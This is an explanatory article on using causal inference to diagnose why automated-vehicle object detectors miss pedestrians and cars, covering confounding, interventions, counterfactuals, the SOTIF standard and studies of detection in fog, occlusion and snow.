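# Causal and statistical explanations of perception failures: weather injection, counterfactual images and the limits of explainable AI for safety

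## Missed detections, conditions and causes

Automated vehicles use detectors to find pedestrians, cars and other objects. Detectors are programs, today nearly always neural networks, that have learned from labelled examples to locate objects in camera images or in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A misdetection is an error a detector makes about an object. The simplest kind is a miss, in which the detector fails to report an object that is there, such as a pedestrian in the road. Misses tend to occur alongside conditions that seem to explain them, such as fog, darkness or a parked van. Such a condition may have caused the miss or only accompanied it, and telling which requires causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with causes and effects.

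In an invented case, a test car is driving along a suburban road at dusk in fog when a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead, her legs hidden by a parked van. The front camera records her, but the detector reports nothing, and the safety driver brakes. An engineer must later use the recording to explain why the detector missed her. The fading light, her dark coat, her distance from the car and the van are all possible causes, along with the fog, which is the most obvious one.

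### From an image to a miss

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network uses these numbers to compute a large set of candidate boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Several candidates usually sit on the same object, so many detectors keep the one with the highest score and delete those that overlap it heavily. The detector then discards boxes that score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps a box that scores 0.62 as a detection and discards one that scores 0.34.

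Suppose the log of the November drive contains a box around the woman with a score of 0.34. Then the network did respond to her, but too weakly. It is hard to tell how weakly from the score alone, because a score is not a probability unless somebody has checked that it behaves like one. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, treats this as a property that engineers can require of a model. For example, about 80% of the objects it reports with a score of 0.8 should be correct detections.

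Evaluators decide whether a detection counts by comparing the predicted box with a labelled box, which a person has usually drawn around the pedestrian. They calculate intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together the boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the ratio is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the ratio drops to 0.33. Evaluators commonly require at least 0.5, so they would accept the first box but count the second as a false positive and the pedestrian as missed.

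The miss rate is the fraction of labelled pedestrians without a matching detection, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector would have reported the woman, but probably also some bins and lampposts. A miss rate therefore means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), for instance, counts misses at the threshold that gives one false positive per ten images.

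The rate also depends on which pedestrians are counted in the denominator. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is not yet a usable requirement. It does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the system must detect one, or how many consecutive failures are tolerable. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue that current metrics for subsets of pedestrians do not allow evaluation suited to the application. They propose to address this with image segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class.

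### Factors in the scene and in the signal

The fog, dusk, distance, coat and van are contextual factors, which are properties of the scene around or on the object. Noise factors, such as sensor grain in low light, motion blur and water drops on the lens, disturb the recorded signal.

An engineer who suspects that sensor grain or fog caused a missed detection can test the suspicion by adding that condition to a stored image. Adding grain requires no distance information, but adding realistic fog requires a distance for every pixel, because fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, expect that in dense fog some perception systems will miss distant objects at a different rate from near ones. They divide the car's surroundings into cells and fit a separate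 model to each.

Authors classify the factors that affect perception in different ways. *A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, 2020) lists sixteen noise factors for lidar, including weather, under five types: differences between manufactured units, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other systems. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts factors by whether they originate in the perceiving machine, its environment, or the target. Many factors have more than one of these origins. Glare, for example, requires both the sun and a camera facing it.

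Williams also shows a hazy road scene in which YOLOv8, a widely used detector, missed vehicles, and says the haze "potentially caused" the failure. "Potentially" is appropriate because the image and the detector's output show only that the haze and the failure occurred together.

### The chain in ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with the risk from a system that runs as built but is not good enough for the situation. The failure on the November road belongs in this category because the camera was sound and the software ran as written. A burnt-out camera chip would fall under another standard, ISO 26262.

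*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) describes the SOTIF standard's model as a chain. A functional insufficiency is present in the system from design time, for example a network that gives low scores to pedestrians with little contrast. On the road, a triggering condition activates it, and the vehicle then shows hazardous behaviour, in this case by not braking. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) stresses that omissions count as hazardous behaviour. If the scenario also contains somebody the vehicle could hit, a hazardous event follows, and it leads to harm if nobody gets it under control. In this case, the safety driver got it under control and prevented harm.

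A miss in one frame need not start the chain. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that a momentary miss may delay braking briefly, which the car can make up for by braking harder afterwards. If the miss persists as the car closes in, there is no room left to do this. Engineers should therefore examine misses over a run of frames, though most of the theory deals with single frames.

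The standard defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. This definition is causal, because an initiator must help set off the reaction rather than merely accompany it. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) explains that engineers can use the standard's term "potential triggering condition" when nobody has yet established that a condition can set off the reaction. Neurohr's examples of potential triggering conditions include both fog and twilight, and the engineer's difficulty is that both were present in her case.

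She may also have to name several conditions at once. Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the triggering condition of a miss as a combination of the missed object and whatever else contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. They add that a condition can change the camera image without triggering a miss. For example, an obstacle's colour always affects the image, but it may or may not be responsible for a particular miss.

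Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definition of a triggering condition depends on the term. They propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, where a hazard is any potential source of harm.

All of this takes place inside an operating domain, the set of conditions for which the maker designs the system: types of road, speeds, light, weather. The domain is also part of the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Burton writes the central claim as a contract. Whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions about the domain, the output must satisfy certain guarantees. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so the claim becomes one about probability:

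P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) ≥ AC

Here AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest probability acceptable in the safety case. Testers estimate the left-hand side from the share of test inputs on which the system fails, which depends on the mix of inputs. If fog is present in 1% of the test images but 6% of real November driving, and the detector does worse in fog, the tests will overstate its performance. Burton concedes that nobody can fully characterise the true mix for road traffic, and argues that a better understanding of the causes of errors would raise confidence in the estimate.

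### Three questions about the fog

Most work on causes in this field uses the theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals.

Association describes which things tend to occur together. If an engineer takes all recorded pedestrians in fog, the share that were missed gives P(miss | fog), the probability of a miss given fog. If this exceeds P(miss | no fog), fog has a statistical influence on misses, whatever causes the difference. Association has no direction. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* with the brightness of an object. Learning that the object is dark changes the probability of a miss,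 and learning of a miss changes the probability that the object is dark, even though a miss does not make the object darker.

Intervention concerns what happens to the miss rate if somebody adds fog. Pearl writes do(...) for the act of setting a factor, so P(miss | do(fog)) is the miss rate that would result if one filled every scene with fog and left alone all conditions that fog does not itself change. The causal effect of fog is the difference

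P(miss | do(fog)) − P(miss | do(no fog))

The effect of fog on the miss rate can differ from the difference between the recorded miss rates with and without fog, because recorded fog is not spread evenly across scenes. If fog is more common around dawn and dusk, many of the pedestrians in fog are also in poor light, and P(miss | fog) includes the effect of poor light. Time of day is then a confounder, a third factor that affects both the factor under study and the error rate.

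A causal graph represents such suppositions with arrows that run from causes to effects. In this case, arrows run from time of day to fog and light, and from fog and light to missed detections. Gansch and colleagues explain that do(fog) means deleting every arrow that points into fog. Time of day then still affects the light but no longer affects whether there is fog.

The arrows are assumptions that someone must justify. Adee and colleagues relied on two lidar experts, whose graph shows weather affecting misses through the road surface, illumination and reflections. Different experts might have drawn an arrow directly from weather to misses, since fog also weakens the laser beam. Determining the do-expression requires such assumptions or an experiment. Passive observation alone is not enough, in Pearl's words, "regardless of how big the data".

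The counterfactual question is about this woman on this evening. Would the detector have reported her without the fog? In Pearl's notation the expression is

P(detection<sub>no fog</sub> | fog, miss)

The term to the right of the bar describes what actually happened, and the term to the left describes what would have happened in the altered scene. The answer for one pedestrian can differ from the average effect. Fog may raise the miss rate over thousands of pedestrians, even though the detector would have missed this one, in a dark coat behind a van, on a clear evening too. Or fog may have little effect on average but still have lowered her score from 0.55 to 0.34.

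A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the two lower levels, but not vice versa. Experiments alone cannot establish what would have happened in a past case. As Pearl remarks, nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it. Gansch and colleagues are slightly more hopeful and hold that experiments or recorded data can answer some counterfactual questions. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one considers the assumptions used along with the data. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each higher level requires strictly stronger assumptions or data.

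A detector is easier to study than a patient because its weights stay the same between runs and an engineer can test it on as many images as she likes. But the engineer doesn't have an image of the same woman at the same moment at dusk without the fog.

### What hangs on the answer

The engineer has to recommend a remedy, such as more foggy training images, a different sensor or a ban on operation in fog, and these suit different causes. More images help if the network has met few pedestrians in fog. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, define a performance limiting factor as one whose presence causes a significant drop in detection accuracy, but they caution that a shortage of training data for that factor may explain the low accuracy. If the fog has removed the contrast between coat and road, more training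 cannot restore it, and the car needs a sensor that works better in fog than a camera does. If dusk caused the miss, the detector may well miss the next pedestrian in a dark coat on a clear evening, even after a remedy for fog.

Unlike the other remedies, the ban excludes foggy scenes from operation rather than removing the fog from them. The miss rate in the remaining driving is P(miss | no fog), which the engineer can calculate from her records without knowing what causes the misses, provided that the records resemble future traffic. Burton expects that for many applications a convincing safety argument may need such restrictions on the operating scenarios. A wrong diagnosis still matters, because if dusk caused the misses, the ban would keep the car off the road on a foggy noon, when it might have driven safely, and allow it to drive on every clear evening.

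Engineers cannot tell from the records whether altering the image or the sensor will reduce misses, because the alteration changes the conditions under which the records were made. Gansch and colleagues construct an example in which brighter objects are missed less often, but misses increase when an engineer responds by having the software brighten the images.

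## Why a factor that accompanies failures need not cause them

The brightening example of Gansch and colleagues has three variables: the weather, an object's luminance (light intensity), and whether a camera-based detector finds the object. In their causal graph, the weather affects luminance, and both affect the detector's result. They made up the probabilities, so the example can show how a correlation misleads, but not how often this happens with real detectors.

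The table below applies their probabilities to 100,000 objects. Each cell gives the number of objects and, in brackets, the share that the detector misses.

| Weather | Low luminance | Medium luminance | High luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3,000 (4.0%) | 24,000 (3.5%) | 33,000 (4.0%) |
| Rain | 6,000 (7.5%) | 18,000 (7.0%) | 6,000 (8.0%) |
| Snow | 6,000 (11.0%) | 3,000 (9.0%) | 1,000 (10.5%) |
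| All weather | 15,000 (8.2%) | 45,000 (5.3%) | 40,000 (4.8%) |

The detector misses 5,505 objects in total, or 5.5%. In every kind of weather, it does worse at high luminance than at medium luminance. But an engineer who had only the bottom row would conclude that more light helps, because the miss rate there falls from 8.2% at low luminance to 4.8% at high.

The bottom row is misleading because weather is a confounder. Of the 40,000 objects with high luminance, 33,000 are in sunshine, where the detector misses few objects at any luminance, and only 1,000 are in snow.

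To find the causal effect, one has to give every object high luminance and leave the weather as it is. There are then 60,000 bright objects in sun, 30,000 in rain and 10,000 in snow. The detector misses 2,400, 2,400 and 1,050 of them, which makes 5,850, or 5.85%. Written as probabilities, the two calculations are:

P(miss | high) = 0.04 × 0.825 + 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.105 × 0.025 ≈ 0.048

P(miss | do(high)) = 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.105 × 0.1 = 0.0585

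Both use the same three miss rates. In the upper line, their weights are the shares of sun, rain and snow among bright objects, and in the lower line they are the shares among all objects. Statisticians call this change of weights adjustment. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, give the general formula, here with a miss as the outcome:

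P(miss | do(x)) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(miss | x, s) P(s)

The sum runs over all combinations of values s of the factors one adjusts for. The formula is correct if these factors meet the back-door criterion. This requires that none of them is an effect of the factor under study, and that together they block every path in the graph that leads from the factor under study to misses and starts with an arrow pointing into that factor. In the example, the only such path runs from luminance back to weather and on to misses, so adjusting for weather is enough.

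The same calculation gives 5.1% for medium luminance and 5.75% for low luminance. High luminance therefore has the lowest miss rate of the three in the records, but would have the highest if somebody set it for all objects.

This matters when the engineer adds software that changes the brightness of images before they reach the detector. If she trusts the correlation, she will brighten them. In the version by Gansch and colleagues, the software then turns a tenth of the low-luminance objects into medium ones and half of the medium ones into high ones. This raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, or about 160 more misses per 100,000 objects. If she goes by the causal effect, she will aim for medium brightness instead. The software then turns 40% of the high-luminance objects and a tenth of the low-luminance ones into medium ones, which lowers the miss rate to 5.39%, or about 110 fewer misses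 per 100,000 objects than without the software.

Gansch and colleagues use the same miss rates for brightness set by software as for natural luminance. Anyone using a real camera would need to check that these rates match, because brightening a dark image also amplifies its sensor noise.

### Measuring the effect

The causal effect as a difference between two miss rates has the full name average causal effect. Engineers also use the ratio of the two rates, the relative causal effect (RCE). If a factor has more than two states, they compare one state, x, with a reference state, x<sub>ref</sub>, which usually represents normal conditions:

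RCE = P(miss | do(x)) / P(miss | do(x<sub>ref</sub>))

Compared with medium luminance, high luminance has an average causal effect of 0.75 percentage points and a relative causal effect of 1.15. The recorded rates give −0.5 points and 0.90, so confounding changes both the direction and the size of the apparent effect.

Neither measure reflects how common the factor is. A rare condition can have a large relative effect and still account for few misses. Engineers can use the risk reduction worth, a measure from fault tree analysis, to estimate what they would gain by removing a condition. It is the overall miss rate divided by the miss rate in the reference state. Gansch and colleagues propose an interventional version, in which the denominator is the miss rate that would result if every object were set to the reference state.

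They compare the two in another constructed example, a system that fuses the outputs of two sensors. Small or occluded objects are difficult for one sensor, and distant objects and dense traffic are difficult for the other. The fused system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. For occlusion, with "none" as the reference state, the risk reduction worth is 2.49 by association but 1.97 by intervention. An engineer relying on the records would therefore expect removing all occlusion to prevent 60% of misses, when it would actually prevent 49%.

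The gap arises because dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and also impairs the other. Unoccluded objects are more often in light traffic, where the second sensor would have found many of them anyway. Object size adds to the confounding, because small objects are easier to hide and harder to detect. Traffic density has no arrows pointing into it in this graph, so the two versions of its measure agree at 4.64.

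Ordinary fault trees cannot reveal a gap between association and intervention, because they trace a failure back to basic events that the analyst assumes are independent. In such a tree, occlusion cannot depend on traffic. Association and intervention then give the same numbers, but only because the analyst has assumed that there is no confounding.

### One failure and its missing twin

Even a correct average effect does not establish why the detector missed the woman on the November road. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, warn against using population averages to support claims about individuals. They describe causal questions in terms of potential outcomes, one for each value the factor could have taken, and we observe only one of these.

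The engineer can rerun her network on any image, but she has no image of the same scene without the fog. A recording from a clear evening would show a different pedestrian in a different coat. If she had left the camera running until the fog lifted, it would have filmed a darker street with nobody stepping off the kerb. She can try to generate the missing image, but she must then show that it differs from the original only in the fog and its effects.

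Even with a perfect pair of images, a failure may not have a single cause. Suppose that fog and dark clothing alone fully determine the detector's result. The table shows two ways they might combine.

| Fog | Dark clothing | If both are necessary | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Found | Found |
| Yes | No | Found | Missed |
| No | Yes | Found | Missed |
| Yes | Yes | Missed | Missed |

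The engineer's recording corresponds to the last row, which is the same in both columns. If the miss required both factors, the detector would have found the woman if there had been no fog or if she had worn a light coat. If either factor was enough, removing only the fog or changing only the coat would not have prevented the miss. Neither factor then passes the usual test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different without it, so the miss appears to have no cause.

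Philosophers and computer scientists discuss the same puzzle using a forest fire. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. In one version the fire needs both, and in the other either is enough. When either is enough, one solution is to test each factor while supposing the other is absent. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains that the fire would depend on the lightning if the arsonist dropped no match, so Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both as causes. On this view, the fog is a cause of the miss in both columns, though its absence would have prevented the miss in only one.

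A cause may also be a poor explanation. According to *Causes and Explanations*, when it takes two arsonists to start a fire, each is a cause, but naming only one does not normally explain the fire. An incident report that attributes a failure to fog alone would have the same defect if the detector works in fog whenever people wear light clothing.

How fog and dark clothing combine also changes fog's average effect. If 30% of pedestrians wear dark clothing, whatever the weather, then fog raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points when a miss requires both factors, and by 70 points when either is enough. An average effect measured in winter may therefore be wrong for summer, when fewer people wear dark coats, even if the detector and the fog are the same.

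In practice, factors mostly shift probabilities, so the contrast is less sharp. In the two-sensor example, heavy occlusion alone multiplies the system's miss rate by about 4, and dense traffic alone by about 8, compared with unoccluded objects in light traffic. Together they multiply it by 32. If the two increases added up, the factor would be about 11, so testing one condition at a time would miss most of this danger.

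### Scores near the threshold

The detector's threshold also makes it hard to say what caused a single miss. Suppose a pedestrian in light fog scores 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.5, and would have scored 0.52 without the fog. The detector would have found him without the fog, so the fog passes the usual test for a cause. But slightly different image compression, or a shift of one pixel, might have raised the score to 0.51. If so, the compression and the image's position pass the test too, though no engineer would call either the reason for the miss.

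To avoid being misled, the engineer can check how much the score changed as well as whether the object went from missed to found. A drop from 0.90 to 0.20 needs an explanation, but a drop from 0.52 to 0.49 may be no larger than the variation she gets from irrelevant changes to the image. She can also count only failures that persist. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests perception in simulated driving and looks for cases where the score does not consistently reach the threshold once the car is within stopping distance. Fog density and the height of the sun had the most influence of the weather settings, but in one run without cloud, rain or fog, a moderate occlusion was enough to delay detection.

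### The probability of necessity

When nobody can produce the missing image, the best available answer about a single miss is a probability. Pearl calls this kind of probability the probability of necessity, and the woman's case, P(detection<sub>no fog</sub> | fog, miss), is an example. For a detector, it is the chance that an object it missed with the factor present would have been found without the factor. Wu and Wang describe it as a formal version of the "but-for" principle in law, under which a defendant is responsible if the harm would not have occurred but for his action.

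The counterpart of the probability of necessity is the probability of sufficiency, the chance that an object the detector found without the factor would have been missed with it. In the clothing example, with 30% of pedestrians in dark clothes, fog has a necessity of 100% and a sufficiency of 30% if a miss requires both fog and dark clothes. If either is enough to cause a miss, the numbers are 70% and 100%. Someone investigating a past miss needs the probability of necessity, while someone deciding whether to let cars drive in fog will care more about sufficiency.

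*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that frequencies alone generally do not determine the probability of necessity, even without confounding. Suppose an ideal experiment finds that the detector misses 100 out of 1,000 pedestrians in fog and 60 out of 1,000 comparable pedestrians in clear air. Perhaps 60 of the 100 pedestrians missed in fog would also have been missed in clear air. Fog then caused the other 40 misses, and the probability of necessity is 40%. But perhaps fog caused all 100 misses and also helped the detector find 60 pedestrians it would have missed in clear air, for example by hiding a dark hedge behind someone in a dark coat. The probability of necessity is then 100%, although the experiment gives the same counts.

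The data therefore yield only bounds. Without confounding, the lower bound is

PN ≥ (P(miss | fog) − P(miss | no fog)) / P(miss | fog)

which is 40% in the example. The upper bound is P(detection | no fog) / P(miss | fog), or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1, as it is here. If fog can never help the detector, an assumption called monotonicity, the lower bound becomes the exact answer. Courts have often held that a factor which more than doubles a risk is responsible for the harm. Tian and Pearl note that this is a cautious rule if there is no confounding, because the probability of necessity must then be above 50%. Fog in the example multiplies the risk by only 1.67, so the rule would clear it, though it might be responsible for every one of the misses.

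Combining an experiment with ordinary records can narrow the bounds a great deal. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with invented data for a lawsuit over a drug. In the experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the formula above would make the drug responsible for only one death in eight. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the experiment's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

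The numbers are contrived, as the authors admit, but the reasoning would work for a detector if an engineer had both trials and road records from the same population. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal graph to tighten such bounds. If the altered images are good enough, an engineer can also compare each one with its original and count how often removing the factor restores a detection.

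### What the records must satisfy

Most engineers start with recordings rather than an experiment, so they have to make several assumptions to draw causal conclusions. Wu and Wang list the standard ones.

The factor must not come in several versions with different effects. "Set rain to yes" is too vague an intervention, because rain may be drizzle or a downpour, and it wets the road, leaves drops on the lens, brings out umbrellas and changes the traffic. Koopmann and colleagues recommend giving such a phenomenon a measurable definition before analysing its effects, and show that even official definitions differ. An American definition they cite puts heavy rain above 7.6 mm in an hour, whereas Germany's weather service requires more than 10 mm. If an analyst sets the threshold far too low, drizzle may dilute the effect of heavy rain until it disappears.

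Even with a threshold for rainfall, an engineer must decide which consequences of rain to count. Rain causes wet roads and brings out umbrellas, so adjusting for them would remove part of its total effect. To choose between a lens wiper and new training images, however, she needs to know how much of the effect passes through each consequence. Gansch and colleagues calculate such path-specific effects for dense traffic in their two-sensor system. About 82% of the traffic's effect passes through the second sensor alone and 2% through occlusion alone, and the rest arises only when both act together.

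Another assumption is that one object's condition does not affect the result for another. This assumption fails in crowds, because pedestrians hide one another and many detectors delete boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one. A person in a bright jacket could therefore cause the detector to miss the person beside him.

Adjustment also requires overlap, which means that the factor is sometimes present and sometimes absent in every group one adjusts for. In the luminance example, bright objects in snow make up only 1% of all objects, but the adjusted estimate gives their miss rate a weight of 10%. A sample of 2,000 objects would contain about 20 of them, with about two misses, and one miss more or less would shift the estimate by half a percentage point. If it never snowed in bright light, one could not estimate this miss rate from the records.

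The records should also represent the traffic in question, but recorded data are usually a selection. Test drivers may stay at home in the thickest fog, and fleet operators rarely keep everything their cameras record. Suppose that a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in any weather, and that 1,000 of 10,000 encounters take place in fog. The operator keeps every encounter in fog, every miss, and a tenth of the rest. The archive then contains 1,000 encounters in fog with 50 misses, and 1,305 in clear air with 450 misses. The miss rate is 5% in fog and 34% in clear air, so fog seems to protect pedestrians although it makes no difference. Fog and misses both make a recording more likely to be kept, so looking only at the kept recordings creates an association between them. Such a common effect is called a collider in a causal graph, and an engineer should not adjust for it or select by it unless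 she can correct for the selection.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the analyst has listed and measured enough of the confounders. If the engineer in the luminance example had never recorded the weather, she would have only the miss rates of 8.2%, 5.3% and 4.8% for low, medium and high luminance. Luminance could be the only influence on these rates, in which case brightening every object would lower the miss rate to 4.8%. The same rates could equally arise as in the table, where weather also has an influence and brightening every object would raise the miss rate to 5.85%. More recordings would make the three rates more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

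*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations leave some questions about interventions open. Similarly, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) notes that algorithms that infer causal graphs from observations can identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence, meaning that they cannot tell apart graphs that imply the same statistical independences. The analyst has to choose among these graphs on other grounds, such as the knowledge that a miss cannot make an object darker. Koopmann and colleagues also point out that drawing an arrow in a graph only allows for an influence, while leaving one out means assuming there is none. An engineer who omits the arrow from an unrecorded factor to misses is therefore making a strong claim, perhaps without noticing.

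A randomised experiment prevents confounding of the factor under study, because chance decides which scenes receive that factor. Comparing its results with ordinary records also shows whether the records were confounded. But nobody can randomly assign fog to public roads, and Koopmann and colleagues consider trials in traffic ethical only if they are expected to reduce the danger or leave it unchanged. They rule out producing black ice, for example. Trials in simulation or on a proving ground avoid these problems, but their results apply to real traffic only if interventions have the same effects in both settings.

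If the engineer cannot run an experiment, she can still ask how strong an unlisted confounder would have to be to overturn her conclusion. Wu and Wang call this sensitivity analysis a fundamental tool. If only a factor several times as influential as weather could reverse the result, she has a reasonable case, but she must still argue from what she knows about roads, cameras and networks that no such factor exists.

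## Inferring causes from recorded data

Most studies of why detectors miss objects begin with a fixed set of recordings. The researchers run a detector on the recordings, note which objects it finds, and look for properties that the missed objects share. This comparison can show more than a statistical influence only if the analysis properly accounts for everything else that varied between scenes.

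### Comparing miss rates

*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) is an early example. It examines Checkerboards, then a leading pedestrian detector, which used hand-designed image features and decision trees instead of a neural network. The researchers ran it on images filmed from a car in Los Angeles and sorted 148 missed pedestrians by hand. Many were small or partly hidden. Others were cyclists or people seen from the side, which the researchers suspected were rare in the training data.

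The small pedestrians also tended to be blurred and badly exposed, so any of these properties might have made them hard to detect. To separate these effects, the researchers measured the size, blur and contrast of each box the detector reported, and plotted each measure against the detector's score. At small sizes, many real pedestrians scored no higher than false alarms. Blur and contrast made no visible difference to this overlap. The researchers concluded that the small number of pixels was the true source of the difficulty.

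Three separate plots are weak evidence for this. If small pedestrians score low and are often blurred, blurred pedestrians should tend to score low even if blur does no harm. The researchers found no such correlation, so either small pedestrians were less blurred than the researchers believed, or another factor masked the correlation. They could have learned more by comparing blurred and sharp pedestrians of the same size.

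Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) had enough data for such comparisons in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. They ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as the nose, hips and ankles, and noted whether each was hidden. The researchers worked out each pedestrian's posture from the angles between these points. For example, they counted the legs as aligned if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together. They then subtracted one group's miss rate from another's. The table gives the average differences over the eight detectors at a score threshold of 0.25, where the average miss rate was 22.5%.

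| Pedestrians missed more often | Compared with | Difference in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden | Same point visible | 4.7 |
| Legs aligned | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
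| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |

The differences depend heavily on the detector. When the left ankle was hidden, the miss rate was 6 percentage points higher for Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, and 33 points higher for YOLOv12-X. With so many pedestrians, chance is not a plausible explanation for these differences. The study's significance tests confirm this, but they cannot rule out a confounder.

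Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked one possible confounder, the pedestrian's size in the image, by repeating the comparisons using only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. Every difference in posture kept its sign, and the one for aligned legs changed by only 0.11 points. Size therefore doesn't explain these results, and distance probably doesn't either, since it largely determines size.

The figures for single joints still mix several factors. Someone behind a parked car usually has both ankles and both knees hidden, so these figures largely measure the same situation several times. The figure for the head also includes cases where the pedestrian's own body hides the joint, such as the eyes of a person walking away from the camera. The detectors missed people seen from behind less often than others, so an umbrella in front of the face may harm detection by more than the 4.7 points measured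 for the head.

The figure for aligned legs could be too high or too low. People with aligned legs are often standing, perhaps in a group at a crossing where others partly hide them, which would inflate the difference. But a stride is easiest to see from the side, and the detectors missed people seen from the side more often, which would raise the miss rate of people with their legs apart and make the difference too small. Comparing only pedestrians with the same orientation and the same hidden joints would remove both problems, and the annotations would allow it.

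### Why detection scores rose with snowfall

Other factors in weather data can reverse the apparent effect of the weather. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) found that lidar detectors were better at finding cars in heavier snow.

Yang and Bos used two collections of winter drives. WADS-3D, which they labelled for the study, comes from Michigan's Upper Peninsula and has 4,100 frames with 30,104 cars. CADC, a Canadian collection, has 7,000 frames from a lidar with 32 laser channels, compared with 64 for WADS-3D. To measure snowfall, they counted the isolated, weakly reflecting points in each frame, which were probably snowflakes. In WADS-3D, the count ranged from 764 to 19,386 per frame. They sorted the frames into bins from light to heavy snowfall, with about the same number of cars in each, and calculated average precision for each bin. This score rises when a detector finds more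 of the cars and falls when it raises more false alarms.

The five detectors tested on WADS-3D had learned from clear-weather data only. For CADC, the detectors were first retrained on half of the frames, with the snow points removed, because the lidar was so different. On WADS-3D, all five detectors scored higher as snowfall got heavier. On CADC, the scores also rose but fluctuated more from bin to bin. On both datasets, the improvement came almost entirely from missing fewer cars.

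Yang and Bos then deleted the snow points from the test frames and ran the detectors again. Because this step changes the input, it resembles an experiment on the flakes in the air. Average precision rose by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D and hardly at all on CADC, but in both collections average precision still increased with snowfall. Flakes in the air therefore lower precision when they are dense enough, but something else that accompanies heavy snowfall raises it by more. The test probably underestimates the harm from the flakes, because deleting snow points cannot restore reflections from cars that the flakes blocked.

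To find out what compensated for the snowflakes, Yang and Bos trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It predicted whether a detector would find a car, based on properties of the car and the scene. They then used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to estimate how much each property contributed to the predictions. In both collections, the number of lidar points on the car was a leading factor, and snowfall contributed almost nothing. The car's distance was also a leading factor in WADS-3D, as was the strength of its reflections in CADC.

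The number of points per car also rose with snowfall, with a correlation across the bins of 0.82 in WADS-3D and 0.73 in CADC. The average distance to the cars in WADS-3D showed no significant trend, so the cars in heavy snow were not simply closer.

Yang and Bos think snow on the cars produces the extra points. The snow makes a car larger and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas smooth paint reflects much of the light away from the sensor. In a separate study, they compared snow-covered vehicles with clean ones and found both effects. They also suggest that flakes close to a car may be mistaken for part of it, and that snow may smooth out the background. The recordings do not show how much each factor contributed.

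The correlations rest on few data points, as the reported p-values correspond to ten bins for WADS-3D and fifteen for CADC. If the heaviest snowfall came from only one or two drives, anything peculiar to those drives, such as a street full of large parked cars, would look like an effect of snow.

Yang and Bos call the number of points a confounder, but the number of points on a car does not affect snowfall. If the present snowfall covers the cars and so adds points, those extra points are part of its effect. The random forest leaves this part out because it already accounts for the number of points when estimating the effect of snowfall. This may be one reason why snowfall appears to matter so little.

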